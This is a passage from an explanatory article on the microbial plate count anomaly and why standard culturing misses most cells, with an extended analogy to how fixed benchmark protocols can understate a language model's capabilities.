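# The plate count anomaly and hidden AI capabilities: do standard tests understate what microbes and models can do?

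## What is the plate count anomaly, and why compare it with AI testing?

The plate count anomaly is the large gap between the number of microbial cells counted under a microscope in a sample of soil or water and the number that grow into colonies on a laboratory plate. In lake water or seawater, often 1% or less of the cells form colonies. Microbiologists have known of the gap in some form since the 1890s. For much of that time, the plate was their main tool for finding out which microbes lived in a place, and it was easy to assume that a cell that formed no colony could not grow.

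People who test AI systems face a similar decision. They give a model a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions, and when it fails one, they have to judge whether it cannot do the task or would have succeeded under different conditions.

### Making a plate count

A plate is a shallow dish containing a medium, a mixture of nutrients that microbes grow on, usually set with a jelly called agar. A cell that lands on the surface and divides enough times produces a visible cluster of descendants called a colony. A colony can also start from several cells stuck together, so microbiologists report counts in colony-forming units (CFU) rather than cells.

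Most natural samples hold too many cells to spread as they are, and the work therefore begins with dilution. The worker mixes a measured volume of the sample into sterile liquid, takes a little of that mixture and dilutes it again, typically tenfold each time. A small measured volume of one of these dilutions goes onto the plate. The worker spreads it evenly, leaves the plate in an incubator at a set temperature for a set time, counts the colonies and multiplies back:

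CFU per ml = (colonies ÷ ml spread on the plate) × dilution factor

Suppose a sample of pond water holds 1,000,000 cells per ml, counted by microscope. After a 1:100 dilution it holds 10,000 cells per ml, so spreading 0.1 ml on a plate deposits 1,000 cells. If five colonies appear, the plate count is 5 ÷ 0.1 × 100 = 5,000 colony-forming units (CFU) per ml, or 0.5% of the microscope count. Assuming each colony grew from a single cell rather than a clump, the other 995 cells formed no visible colonies.

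Five colonies are too few for a reliable count. *Experimental setup and image processing method for automatic enumeration of bacterial colonies* puts the ideal at around 100 per plate, and *Ameliorating quality and vase life of Solidago canadensis flowers*, a study of cut flowers, used only plates with 20 to 300 colonies. A count that averages five can vary by chance from about two to nine. A careful worker would also spread the 1:10 dilution, which should give about 50 colonies from the same water. That would make the 0.5% figure more precise, but the gap would remain, because ordinary sampling error can't reduce a count from a thousand to five.

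The invented figures are close to real ones. Heins and Harder (2022), in *Particle-associated bacteria in seawater dominate the colony-forming microbiome on ZoBell marine agar*, sampled the North Sea off the island of Helgoland. On 25 April 2018 they counted about 1,100,000 cells per ml under the microscope but only 5,433 CFU per ml on plates, again 0.5%. They diluted the water in tenfold steps with sterile artificial seawater and spread 0.2 ml on each plate of ZoBell marine agar, the standard medium for marine bacteria for more than 60 years. They counted only colonies wider than one millimetre, so a cell that produced a half-millimetre colony was treated as if it had not grown.

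### Counting cells directly

A direct count does not depend on growth. The microscopist usually draws a measured volume of water through a filter too fine for bacteria to pass, stains the cells with a dye that glows when it binds to DNA, and counts the glowing specks in a number of microscope fields, then scales the average up to the whole filter. Heins and Harder used filters with a working area of 1,195 square millimetres. If 1 ml of the pond water in the example went through one of them, about 840 cells would land on each square millimetre, and a field of a hundredth of a square millimetre would show about eight.

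This method can overcount living cells, because a dead cell that still contains DNA glows too. Kell, Potgieter and Pretorius (2015), in *Individuality, phenotypic differentiation, dormancy and ‘persistence’ in culturable bacterial systems*, note that such stains show whether cells are present or active, but not whether they can grow. The difference between the two counts therefore includes dead cells, injured cells and living cells that did not grow on that plate. In the example, all 995 cells in that difference could be dead. Kell and colleagues think death is the least likely of the general explanations, but the two counts alone cannot rule it out.

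### From Winterberg to Staley and Konopka

Robert Koch introduced plate counting in 1881, and within a few years it had become the usual way to measure bacteria in water. *Zur Methodik der Bakterienzählung* (Winterberg, 1898) examined the method and identified three assumptions behind it: each germ produces one colony, every viable germ grows under the chosen conditions, and the counter can see and tell apart all the colonies. Winterberg worried most that the errors all lowered the count, so they added up instead of partly cancelling as ordinary errors would.

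He found the second assumption especially problematic because it required the best possible conditions for every species, and no single set of conditions could be best for all the species in a mixture. He cited an 1891 experiment in which adding a little extra soda to the gelatine raised the number of germs found in drinking water more than sixfold.

Winterberg compared his plate counts with counts from a counting chamber, a ruled glass cell of the kind physicians already had. In his first five cultures, the plate counts were 23% to 94% lower than the chamber counts. Because the chamber counts might have included dead cells, he also tested species that swim, since a swimming cell must be alive. In one culture where every cell was moving, he counted 750 million cells per ml with the chamber and roughly 200 million with the plates, a shortfall of about 72%.

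*Diversity of Myxobacteria* credits Winterberg with the first description of the anomaly, and Bellali, Lagier and colleagues (2021), in *Running after ghosts*, also trace it to him. But Winterberg worked with pure cultures of familiar species that grow well in the laboratory, such as *Staphylococcus aureus* and the typhoid bacillus. Much of the shortfall in his plate counts came from crowding. With *Escherichia coli*, it shrank from 44.5% to 16.7% as he put fewer cells on each plate. He showed that a plate count can miss living cells, but his cultures could not have settled whether nature held kinds of cell that the usual plates hardly ever grew.

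Evidence on that came from natural and waste waters. *The Number of Bacteria in Sewage and Sewage Effluents*, by Winslow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared plate counts on several media with a new method of direct counting. In 1911 J. Amann described how to count water bacteria directly with the ultramicroscope, which makes very small particles visible by the light they scatter. The clearest early comparison is A. S. Razumov's, published in Russian in 1932. According to *Cultivating marine bacteria under laboratory conditions*, Razumov counted bacteria from a range of waters both under the microscope and on Koch's plates. In waters with few or moderate nutrients, the microscope counts were higher by several orders of magnitude. Jannasch and Jones reported similar results for seawater in 1959.

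Steen, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2019), in *High proportions of bacteria and archaea across most biomes remain uncultured*, begin their account with Razumov. That is the better starting point for the anomaly as microbiologists now understand it, because Razumov's cells came from the wild and the gap was far too wide for crowding to explain. Razumov's paper was long hard to consult for anyone who didn't read Russian. Lloyd and colleagues (2018), in *Phylogenetically Novel Uncultured Microbial Cells Dominate Earth Microbiomes*, had it translated and put the original and the English version online.

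In 1985, James Staley and Allan Konopka reviewed ways of measuring what microbes do in water and soil and named the discrepancy "the great plate count anomaly". BioNumbers' *Percent of microbial species that have been cultured* quotes their rule of thumb that, for bacteria that feed on organic matter, researchers generally recovered at most 1% of the total. Epstein wrote in *The phenomenon of microbial uncultivability* (2013) that some of the finest microbiologists had worked on the gap without closing it. *Throughput and compartmentalization shape bacterial recovery in droplet- and plate-based cultivation* lists suspected causes ranging from unknown nutritional needs to the absence of partner species.

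### How a routine AI evaluation works

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce written replies to text. Testers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or longer jobs such as finding a bug in a program.

The tester also chooses a prompt, a token budget, a scaffold and the number of attempts allowed per task. The prompt is the text the model receives, which includes the task, some instructions and perhaps a few solved examples. The token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write while working on one task. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools and memory and lets the model act in steps, for instance by running a program, reading the error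 message and trying again. The test produces a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved.

Together, these conditions form the protocol. A plate count also has a protocol, which covers the medium, the dilution, the temperature, the incubation time and the minimum size at which a colony is counted.

Suppose a benchmark contains 200 programming problems. The tester introduces each one with the same short instruction, allows 20,000 tokens, and accepts a single program, which the model can't run before submitting. The model solves 10 problems and scores 5%. A second team then tests the same model, with its weights unchanged, but allows 200,000 tokens per problem and adds a scaffold that lets it run and correct its programs. The model now solves 70 problems and scores 35%.

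Testers call the second team's work elicitation, which means finding conditions under which a model shows what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given protocol and the best score it gets under other conditions. If the second team's score is the best so far, the gap here is 30 percentage points. A capability is what the model can do under a stated range of conditions, so "solves 35% of these problems with 200,000 tokens and a way to run code" describes one, while "can program" is too vague to test. A third team might reach 50%, so the 35% is a lower bound, meaning that the best achievable score is at least that high. This assumes that the model solved the problems rather than reproducing answers from its training text.

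Fine-tuning is a more drastic step because it trains the model further, which changes its internal parameters. Anyone who fine-tunes a model before testing it is therefore testing a somewhat different model.

Testers are right to hold a protocol fixed, because if one model gets a larger budget than another, their scores do not show which is better at the tasks. Laboratories standardise their plates for the same reason, and standard plates work well for many purposes. *Experimental setup and image processing method for automatic enumeration of bacterial colonies* describes a laboratory that grows a known strain of *E. coli* to measure how well ultraviolet light disinfects liquids. A plate count suits this purpose because the strain grows readily on the medium and the laboratory wants to know how many cells can still form colonies after treatment. It is a mistake, however, to read a standard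 count as a census of everything alive in a lake, or a benchmark score as a full account of what a model can do.

### The comparison

Kell and colleagues advise against the word "nonculturable" because nobody can try every combination of conditions that might make a cell grow. They also say that whether a cell appears dormant, meaning alive but reversibly not dividing, depends on the experiment as well as the cell. If so, a cell's failure to form a colony on one medium does not show that it cannot grow. AI testing raises the similar question of whether failure under one protocol shows that a model lacks a capability.

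In this comparison, the model corresponds to the water sample, its abilities to the cells, and a solved task to a colony. The prompt, budget and scaffold correspond to the growth medium and incubation. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so its only support is the reasoning behind it.

The comparison can be used to argue for a modest claim or an ambitious one. The modest claim is that a single failure does not prove inability. This is true, but it hardly needs support from microbes, since a chemist who fails an exam in a language she cannot read may still know chemistry. The ambitious claim is that routine AI tests miss a large share of what models can do, and for similar reasons. The history of microbiology can suggest where to look for those reasons, such as the errors in a single direction that worried Winterberg, but it cannot show how large the effect is in AI. A recovery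 of 0.5% from the North Sea is no evidence that a model scoring 5% has twenty or two hundred times as much ability as its score shows.

The two cases also differ from the start, because Razumov could see the cells that his plates had missed, while no instrument counts a model's abilities apart from its performance. The denominator of a benchmark score is just the number of tasks the tester chose to set. Some failed tasks may reflect abilities that the test didn't bring out, like living cells on the wrong medium, and others may reflect abilities the model lacks, like dead cells, but the score is the same either way. Winterberg distinguished living cells from dead ones by an independent sign of life, movement. For a model, the nearest equivalent is success at the same task after the tester changes the conditions but not the model.

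## How many microbes remain uncultured, and what does "culturable" mean?

Staley and Konopka's 1% was the share of cells that researchers had managed to grow with one protocol. Later writers often took it to mean that only 1% of microbes can be cultured at all. In 2018 and 2019, microbiologists published seemingly opposite answers to how much remains uncultured, partly because they were counting different things.

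### Three meanings of "1%"

Martiny (2019), in *High proportions of bacteria are culturable across major biomes*, found three meanings in the literature for the claim that only 1% of microbes are culturable. Some authors mean that only 1% of the cells in a community would grow with any existing method. Others mean that only 1% of the taxa (groups of closely related organisms, such as species) would grow. Still others mean only that 1% of cells form colonies on a standard agar plate.

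These figures can differ widely, as the pond water from the earlier example shows. Suppose the 1,000 cells on the plate belong to 50 species, one with 510 cells and 49 with 10 cells each. Five cells of the common species form colonies, so 0.5% of the cells grew. Suppose also that microbiologists know a better medium for the common species but have never grown any of the others. Then they know how to grow only one of the 50 species, or 2%, but that species accounts for 51% of the cells.

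Martiny had trouble finding where the saying came from. Many papers cite a 2002 review by Torsvik and Øvreås, which gives neither a source nor an analysis for it. Others cite a 1995 review by Rudolf Amann and colleagues, which has a table listing plate counts beside direct counts, so Martiny thinks the claim about standard plates is probably the original one. In a search of recent papers, however, he found that authors more often meant all cells or all taxa, and that many were too vague to classify. Steen admits in *Quantifying the uncultureds* that he assumed the saying was true for about 15 years. In 2021, the commentary *Expanding Culturomics from Gut to Extreme Environmental Settings* described a "1% culturability paradigm" as still existing.

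### What plates recover

The 1% figure is roughly right for standard plates, but it poorly predicts the result for any particular sample. Lloyd and colleagues collected 347 experiments from 26 studies of lakes, rivers, drinking water, seawater, soils, animal hosts, and sediments and rock below ground. In the median experiment, 0.5% of the cells in the direct count grew. Steen and colleagues report that the middle half of the results ranged from 0.025% to 4.3%, about a 170-fold difference. A few studies reached 70% or more, including one of lakes where volcanic ash had recently fallen.

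Newer techniques can culture a much larger share of cells. In 38 results from fish guts, rice paddies, farm soils, surface marine sediments and nutrient-rich lakes, Lloyd and colleagues found yields of 25%, give or take 20 percentage points. These yields are only loosely comparable with the 0.5% figure because the samples came from a narrower set of habitats. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that 99% of cells can't grow by any known method.

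Lloyd and colleagues note, however, that the newer techniques had brought new families of microbes into culture at most, and nothing more distantly related to those already grown. The share of cells that grew also roughly matched the share belonging to families already in culture. They infer that the techniques mostly revived cells whose relatives microbiologists had grown before, while more distant lineages remained uncultured.

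### Identifying microbes without growing them

Microbiologists usually use the 16S rRNA gene to identify a cell without growing a colony, so they can judge how distantly it is related to any cultured microbe. All bacteria have this gene, and so do archaea, another large group of single-celled microbes. It encodes an RNA molecule in the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins. Some stretches of its roughly 1,500 DNA letters are nearly the same in all species, which makes the gene easy to find, and others vary enough to tell species apart.

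A researcher extracts DNA from soil or water, reads the 16S genes in it and compares each with genes from cultured organisms. Researchers commonly assign two microbes to the same species if their 16S genes are at least 97% alike, which allows about 45 differences in 1,500 letters. Lloyd and colleagues treated a match of 96.6% or more as the same species or genus. They placed a microbe in an uncultured phylum, one of the broadest divisions of life, if its best match fell below 86%. They describe these limits as proxies because the gene changes at different rates in different lineages.

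On this basis they estimated that 81% of the microbial cells on Earth belong to genera with no cultured member, and 25% to phyla with none. The main exception was the human body, where most microbes belonged to cultured genera.

In an independent commentary, *Sizing Up the Uncultured Microbial Majority*, Hug (2018) questioned the exact figures. Other researchers had set the threshold for a new phylum at 75% to 83%, and at 80% the share in uncultured phyla might be much lower. Reclassifying the cells would not make them more closely related to cultured ones, though. Hug also distrusted the abundance estimates, which Lloyd and colleagues made by counting the short DNA fragments that matched each gene, because a fragment from a region that barely varies can match the wrong species. She still considered the main finding robust: cells from distant, uncultured lineages dominate most environments.

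### The 2019 dispute

Martiny reached a very different answer with the same gene. He took 40 communities from the human body, air, ocean, lakes, soil and marine sediment, drew 100 sequences at random from each, and searched a public database for the closest cultured organism. With 97% similarity as the cutoff, an average of 52% of the sequences and 35% of the taxa had a close cultured relative. The typical best match was above 99% for microbes from humans but only about 93% for those from marine sediment. Martiny concluded that many, if not most, abundant lineages were already in culture.

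Steen, a co-author of Lloyd's paper, recounts in *Quantifying the uncultureds* that its conflict with Martiny's paper might have gone unnoticed if Cameron Thrash had not posted a link to Martiny's on Twitter. Within an hour and a half, Alex Crits-Christoph had analysed a large set of soil sequences and found that very few were close to those of any cultured microbe. Seven researchers, none of whom knew all the others personally, then wrote a reply in about two weeks.

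Their first objection was to how Martiny's sequences had been obtained. Researchers had copied the genes many times with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) before reading them. PCR needs primers, short pieces of DNA that attach to matching stretches of the gene and start the copying. Primers designed from known organisms may fit unknown ones badly, and Martinez-Porchas, Villalpando-Canchola and colleagues (*How conserved are the conserved 16S-rRNA regions?*, 2017) note that nobody has shown any primer to be truly universal. Repeated copying magnifies the effect of a small mismatch. Suppose two microbes are equally common, but each cycle copies all of one microbe's genes and only 90% of the other's. After 30 cycles, the first will seem 4.7 times as common as the second.

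Researchers can avoid this by reading all the DNA in a sample and picking out the 16S genes afterwards, an approach called metagenomics. Steen and colleagues found that the share of bacteria from cultured species was 1.8 times as large in PCR surveys as in metagenomes, while the share from uncultured phyla was only about half as large. These ratios are approximate because the surveys covered different samples from the same kinds of environment.

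Steen and colleagues also objected that Martiny's similarity score ignored gaps, which are places where one gene has letters the other lacks. Suppose two genes differ at 30 of 1,500 shared positions, which makes them 98% alike. If one of them also has 30 extra letters and each counts as a difference, the figure drops to about 96%, below the 97% cutoff.

They then examined about 48,000 sequences that another team had collected by a method free of primer bias. Only 6% were more than 97% identical to any cultured organism in the larger of their two reference databases.

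This 6% should be compared with Martiny's 35%, not his 52%, because each of the 48,000 sequences stood for one taxon. Primers and scoring do not explain all of the gap between 6% and 35%. Martiny had found that the share of taxa with a cultured relative falls as researchers read more sequences, because they pick up more rare species, so he expected a low share from a very large survey. Steen and colleagues complained that 100 sequences per sample would miss many of the taxa present.

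For cells, Martiny's 52% should be compared with the 19% left over from Lloyd and colleagues' estimate. Primers explain part of this difference. In Lloyd and colleagues' data, 37% of the bacterial sequences from PCR surveys came from cultured species or genera, compared with 28% in metagenomes after adjusting for abundance. The two studies also weighted environments differently. Martiny averaged over samples, so a sample from the human body counted as much as one from marine sediment. Lloyd and colleagues weighted each environment by the number of cells it holds, and by their figures almost 90% of those cells live in marine sediment, soil and the ground beneath. Lloyd and colleagues' estimate is therefore the better one for the planet as a whole.

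The last objection applies to all these percentages. Steen and colleagues argue that a close match in one gene does not show that a microbe will grow, because strains of one species can differ greatly in the conditions they need. Kashtan and colleagues (2014) found hundreds of genetically distinct subpopulations within *Prochlorococcus*, an abundant marine bacterium. Some cells of a population may also be dormant while others are dividing. If the objection is right, neither the 6% nor the 52% measures culturability. They measure only how many microbes have a relative in culture.

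Martiny replied in 2020. *環境中の微生物はどれくらい培養できるか？* (Isobe, 2020), a Japanese summary of the exchange, reports the reply's main point as being that the original paper was about the 1% saying, which is wrong even if the objections hold. This is a fair defence of the paper's narrower aim, since even 6% is well above 1%, but it does not support the broader conclusion that most abundant lineages are already in culture.

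Fierer (2019) had already written in *The Great Plate 'Debate'* that the two original papers' findings were much closer than their titles suggested. Isobe agrees, and attributes the papers' different messages to how the researchers framed the question, defined their terms and chose their assumptions. Isobe also notes that both sides wanted more culturing. Steen and colleagues feared that an inflated figure would discourage funders from paying for it, while Martiny thought the 1% saying had discouraged researchers, himself included, from trying.

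### From "unculturable" to "uncultured"

Steen and colleagues agreed with Martiny that microbiologists should retire the 1% axiom. They also argued that "culturable" makes sense only for specified culturing conditions, and that nobody can know whether a microbe is culturable until someone has cultured it. They therefore recommended saying "uncultured" instead of "unculturable". Kell and colleagues had advised against "nonculturable" for much the same reason.

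Bellali and colleagues likewise call the idea of unculturable bacteria highly speculative. *Extensive culturomics of 8 healthy samples enhances metagenomics efficiency* reports that microbiologists once considered 80% of gut bacteria uncultivable, but that cultures now account for 67% of the diversity that sequencing finds in the gut.

Laboratories can measure culturability under stated conditions. *Influence of Substrate Concentration on the Culturability of Heterotrophic Soil Microbes* defines it as the number of cells that grew into detectable cultures divided by the number put into the growth chambers. The researchers diluted soil microbes into small wells of liquid medium and found a culturability of about 20% after 11 weeks. The figure depended on how long they waited and, to some extent, on the medium.

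The result would also have changed with a stricter test of success. Of the 214 wells that showed growth, 182 yielded cultures that kept growing after transfer to a flask, and the researchers confirmed that 133 of those cultures contained a single kind of microbe. A laboratory that needs a pure strain would count only those 133.

The culturable share also depends on whether one counts cells or taxa. *Sequencing-guided re-estimation and promotion of cultivability for environmental bacteria* describes an experiment on six soil samples and five samples of activated sludge, the microbial mass that treats sewage. Using several media and oxygen conditions, the researchers found that the share of taxa that grew was about 2.8 to 6 times the share of cells. This difference is unsurprising, because a taxon counts as grown even if only one of its cells grows.

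"Uncultured" is also ambiguous. Lloyd and colleagues' data list *Pelagibacter*, one of the most abundant bacteria in seawater, as uncultured. Microbiologists have grown it in pure culture, but it was listed that way because it had not met the formal requirements for a recognised name, which include growing again from stored cells. Fierer points out that a microbe listed as cultured may be hardly more accessible than an uncultured one, since the person who grew it may have been lucky or left no usable record of the method.

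The newer word also leaves open whether some microbes will never grow alone. An order is a rank between family and phylum, and some whole orders have no cultured member. Lloyd and colleagues propose that cells from these orders resist culturing for more basic reasons than dormancy, such as dependence on a partner species. Hug doubts that the boundary between cultured and uncultured groups will last, because several teams have grown highly unusual organisms with fairly routine methods. Lloyd and colleagues themselves cite two microbes from previously uncultured phyla, *Nitrosopumilus* and *Abditibacterium utsteinense*, that grew after many months on very little food.

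Far more than 90% of known species of bacteria and archaea have never been grown in a laboratory, though the exact fraction is disputed, according to *Discovery and cultivation of prokaryotic taxa in the age of metagenomics* (Jiménez, Marasco and colleagues, 2026). Microbiologists have formally described just under 22,000 species. They now describe about 1,000 new ones a year, up from about 100 in the 1980s and 1990s.

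The share of species that have been described depends on an estimate of the total, which nobody can check directly. Liu, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and challenges of using metagenomic data*, cite a prediction of 2.2 to 4.3 million species-like groups, which would put the share at 0.5% to 1%. Jiménez and colleagues refer to predictions in the trillions. Even if there were only one trillion species, the 22,000 described would be about two in every hundred million.

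## Why do living cells fail to grow on a standard plate?

In the pond-water example, 995 of the 1,000 cells on the plate formed no colony. Kell and colleagues give four general explanations for why a cell forms no colony: it cannot grow on that medium, the medium killed it, it was already dead, or it is dormant. More than one may apply to the same cell. For example, a starved cell might be dormant in the pond and then die on the plate.

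An empty patch of agar looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, microbiologists usually change one condition and plate the same sample again. If more colonies appear, the extra cells must have been alive all along. If no more appear, microbiologists can conclude little, because a different change might have worked. Kell and colleagues point out that even a colony shows only that the original cell was alive in the past, because that cell has divided by the time anyone sees the colony.

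### The wrong food, air or waiting time

No medium suits every microbe, and some have unusual needs. *Legionella pneumophila*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, needs a lot of the amino acid cysteine. Researchers tried for decades to grow the bacterium that causes Whipple's disease by itself, and succeeded only when they supplied several common amino acids that it cannot make. Kell and colleagues add that LB broth, a common laboratory medium, is not particularly rich in nutrients, despite its reputation.

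Too much food can also keep cells from growing. Many microbes in water and soil live close to starvation, and Kell and colleagues find it unsurprising that these grow better on weak media than on strong ones. In *The dormant blood microbiome in chronic, inflammatory diseases*, a review that shares several authors with Kell's, Potgieter, Bester and colleagues (2015) mention "substrate-accelerated death", in which cells that are growing slowly or not at all die faster when given the substance they feed on. Microbiologists have known about this effect for decades, and also that some soil bacteria will grow if they first spend time in a weak broth.

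Oxygen matters most for microbes from places that have little of it. Bellali and colleagues sorted the bacteria in human stool and found 735 taxa among the live cells, of which 525 were anaerobic, meaning they live without oxygen. Most of these would form no colonies on an ordinary plate left in air.

Other cells grow, but too slowly for anyone to notice. A single cell must go through about 20 doublings to form a colony of a million. *Escherichia coli* can double every 20 minutes in a good medium, so it reaches that size in less than seven hours. *How to overcome the limitation of conventional cultivation of organisms* (Kamagata, 2017) describes isolates that take more than three weeks to double on average, which would need over a year. Kamagata thinks researchers used to the speed of *E. coli* tend to overlook such microbes.

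Incubating plates for longer can reveal new organisms. For *Isolation of Previously Uncultured Slow-Growing Bacteria* (2018), Kato, Yamagishi and colleagues spread forest soil and pond sediment on plates and isolated 172 colonies that took more than a week to appear. One was so distantly related to known bacteria that it could represent a new order.

### Missing neighbours

Microbiologists have to space cells out on a plate to get separate colonies, and the standard practice is to put at most about 10,000 cells on each plate. Cells in soil live much closer together. Spacing them out separates each cell from neighbours that would release or consume substances around it.

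Some microbes cannot grow without a partner. Kamagata and Tamaki describe how two microbes may share the energy from breaking down a substance where there is no oxygen. Typically, the first microbe gives off hydrogen, and its reaction yields enough energy only while the second keeps the hydrogen scarce. Alone, the first stops growing no matter how much food it has. Kamagata suggests, as a deliberately extreme statement, that microbes able to grow in pure culture may be the exception.

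Seo, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *High-density microdroplet cultivation reveals the essential role of microbial interactions*, measured how much neighbouring cells affect growth in two Japanese samples, one of forest soil and one of activated sludge. They mixed the cells into a warm gel containing a weak nutrient medium and stirred it into oil, which broke the gel into droplets 10 to 30 micrometres wide. About one droplet in ten held a single cell. They then washed away the surfactant, a soap-like substance that keeps droplets apart, and put the droplets in plain mineral oil, where they clumped together. This let dissolved compounds pass between droplets while the cells stayed in place.

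The researchers used *E. coli* to test whether cells and small molecules could move between droplets. After 375 hours among droplets containing the bacterium, none of 1,000 initially empty droplets showed any growth, so cells were not moving between them. When the researchers mixed in droplets containing sodium azide, a poison, the *E. coli* in other droplets grew poorly, so small molecules were moving between droplets.

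The samples from soil and sludge gave these average shares of cells forming colonies, taking the highest value reached in each run:

| Sample | Clumped droplets | Dispersed droplets | Agar plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest soil | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Activated sludge | 24.6% | 2.8% | 1.8% |

The first and last columns alone would prove little. Seo and colleagues counted any cluster of four or more cells in a droplet as a colony, whereas a colony on a plate had to be visible, and a droplet of gel in oil differs from an agar plate in many other ways. The dispersed droplets controlled for these differences. They had the same gel, medium and four-cell rule, but surfactant in the oil kept each one isolated. Their results were close to those of the plates, so neither the lenient definition of a colony nor the gel can explain the gain. Letting the droplets touch raised the yield almost ninefold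 in both samples.

Besides contact, the only remaining difference was that the dispersed droplets sat in oil containing surfactant. If the surfactant harmed cells, the comparison would overstate the benefit of neighbours. But cells in the dispersed droplets did no worse than cells on plates, which had no surfactant.

Seo and colleagues then looked for neighbours that could help eight previously isolated strains, which formed few colonies after starvation. For seven of them, they found a helper strain whose used culture liquid raised the number of colonies. When they grew three starved soil strains with their helpers in clumped droplets, 17%, 29% and 100% of the cells formed colonies. For most of the eight strains, fewer than 5% of cells had formed colonies on plates or alone in dispersed droplets.

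The need for other species is less clear than the need for nearby cells of any kind. Four of the eight strains did about three to four times better in clumped droplets with only their own kind. Adding the rest of the community produced a statistically significant further gain for all four sludge strains, but not for the soil strains.

Nobody has identified the compounds involved. The researchers sterilised the helpers' culture liquid with heat before testing it, which would destroy most enzymes, so the effect probably does not depend on one. The active substance could be a nutrient or a signal to start growing, or it could neutralise something harmful in the medium. Even among neighbours, about 88% of the soil cells and 75% of the sludge cells formed no colony.

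### Plates that harm cells

Laboratories sterilise most media in an autoclave, a pressurised steam chamber that heats them to about 121°C. The heat kills stray microbes, but it also makes the ingredients react with one another.

Kamagata's group discovered one such reaction after first drawing the wrong conclusion. They had isolated *Gemmatimonas aurantiaca*, the first cultured member of its phylum, and found that it formed hardly any colonies on agar but grew well on gellan gum, a gelling agent that bacteria produce. They treated it as a model case of a microbe that grows poorly on agar. About five years later, they found that it grew very well on agar if they autoclaved the phosphate, a salt that supplies phosphorus and keeps the acidity stable, separately and mixed it in just before the gel set.

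In *A hidden pitfall in the preparation of agar media undermines microorganism cultivability*, Tanaka, Kawasaki and colleagues (2014) tried the same change on samples of soil, sediment and water, and all of them produced more colonies. Chemical analysis of the ordinary plates pointed to hydrogen peroxide, the active ingredient of many bleaches, which forms when hot agar and phosphate react. According to Kamagata, more phosphate produces more peroxide. The medium for *G. aurantiaca* contained 10 millimoles of phosphate per litre, and some recipes use 40.

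Estimates of how much this helps vary. Discover's *A Better Way to Grow Cells* reported a roughly tenfold increase in survival and declared a 120-year-old mystery solved. *Critical Effect of H2O2 in the Agar Plate* (Watanabe, Igarashi and colleagues, 2022), written partly by members of the original team, reported a gain of twofold or more across several environmental samples. If 0.5% of cells grow on an ordinary plate, 99% still fail to grow after a doubling, and 95% after a tenfold increase. Kamagata's complaint to Discover that "nobody cared about the media recipe" is fair, but the recipe accounts for only part of the anomaly.

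Other experiments support the finding. *Comparative Analysis of the Cultured and Total Bacterial Community*, a study of soil around wheat roots, reports lower yields when agar and phosphate were autoclaved together. In *Improved Isolation of Uncultured Anaerobic Bacteria*, Kato, Terashima and colleagues (2020) cultured microbes from wastewater sludge without oxygen and got two to three times as many colonies when they autoclaved agar and phosphate separately. They recovered Clostridia, a class of mostly oxygen-intolerant bacteria, only on the separately prepared plates.

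Autoclaving can create several harmful substances, so comparing two recipes does not isolate the effect of peroxide. Watanabe and colleagues therefore made low-peroxide plates by a single recipe, without added phosphate, and stirred in measured amounts of peroxide after autoclaving. They then spread water from beside a university pond in Sapporo on the plates. Compared with plates containing 1.8 micromoles of peroxide per litre, the colony count fell by 20% at 3.2 micromoles, by more than 60% at 8.3 and by more than 80% at 17.3. The highest concentration is about what the group had measured in conventionally made plates.

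All five familiar laboratory species that the researchers tested, including *E. coli*, grew at 48.8 micromoles, and *Bacillus subtilis* grew at 225. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that this tolerance may have helped such species become standard laboratory strains. If so, a laboratory that checks new plates with *E. coli*, as many would, is using an organism especially unlikely to reveal the problem.

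The results came from one pond, and other waters may differ. The results may also understate the effect, because natural fresh water contains peroxide only in the nanomolar range, and some cells could have failed to grow even on the mildest plates.

*Self-cloning of the Catalase Gene in Environmental Isolates Improves Their Colony-forming Abilities* (Watanabe, Igarashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that two of the sensitive strains had intact genes for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down peroxide. The researchers detected neither expression of these genes nor catalase activity in the cells. At 13.3 micromoles of peroxide, the strains' colony counts fell about 100,000-fold. The researchers then inserted extra copies of each strain's own catalase genes, attached to a strong promoter, the stretch of DNA that turns a gene on. The altered strains kept their full colony counts at the same dose.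 The genes therefore worked, but the experiment doesn't show that the original cells could have switched them on strongly enough by themselves.

Solid media can also contain harmful by-products other than peroxide. *Overcoming gelling agent–derived inhibitory factors enables the cultivation of fastidious nitrifiers* (Peng, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes eight strains of nitrifiers, microbes that live by oxidising ammonia or nitrite. All eight grew well in liquid. On solid media, seven formed no colonies with agar, agarose (a purified form of agar) or gellan gum, and the eighth grew only on agar. The researchers had autoclaved the phosphate separately, so peroxide was an unlikely cause.

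To test whether the three gels contained something toxic, researchers soaked each autoclaved gel in water overnight, filtered off the liquid and added it to a liquid culture of *Nitrospira* ND1. All three extracts stopped the strain from oxidising nitrite, but *E. coli* grew in all of them. The mixtures contained too little peroxide to measure, and adding catalase made no difference, even though the same dose removed 10 millimoles of peroxide per litre within ten minutes in a separate test.

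Washing the gels removed nearly all the toxicity, but autoclaving the washed gels brought it back. The heating must produce the toxin, which nobody has yet identified. All four nitrite-oxidising strains and an ammonia-oxidising archaeon formed colonies on washed gellan gum. The method also yielded new nitrifiers from soil, fresh water and sludge.

Washing the gels did not help every strain. Two ammonia-oxidising bacteria did not grow on any of the washed gels. One could grow in liquid containing agar or gellan extract, so the toxin was probably not its main obstacle. ND1 grew on washed gellan gum but not on washed agar, although washed agar no longer harmed it in liquid. Something else about a solid surface must prevent these strains from growing.

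These experiments show that a plate can prevent living cells from forming colonies, but not whether it kills them or only stops them from dividing. Kell and colleagues also warn that cells killed by a medium are hard to distinguish from cells that were already dead when they reached it. Watanabe's plates help distinguish the two for a whole sample, but not for any single cell. The plates received the same water and differed only in peroxide, so the colonies missing from the plates with more peroxide represent cells that were alive when they landed.

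### Dormant cells

A dormant cell may fail to grow even on a suitable medium. In the classic demonstration, from the 1940s, Bigger treated cultures of *Staphylococcus* with enough penicillin that it was expected to kill every cell. About one in a million survived. Resistant mutants would have produced resistant descendants, but the survivors' descendants, grown in fresh broth, were as susceptible as the original culture. Because penicillin kills only dividing cells, Bigger concluded that the survivors had not been dividing.

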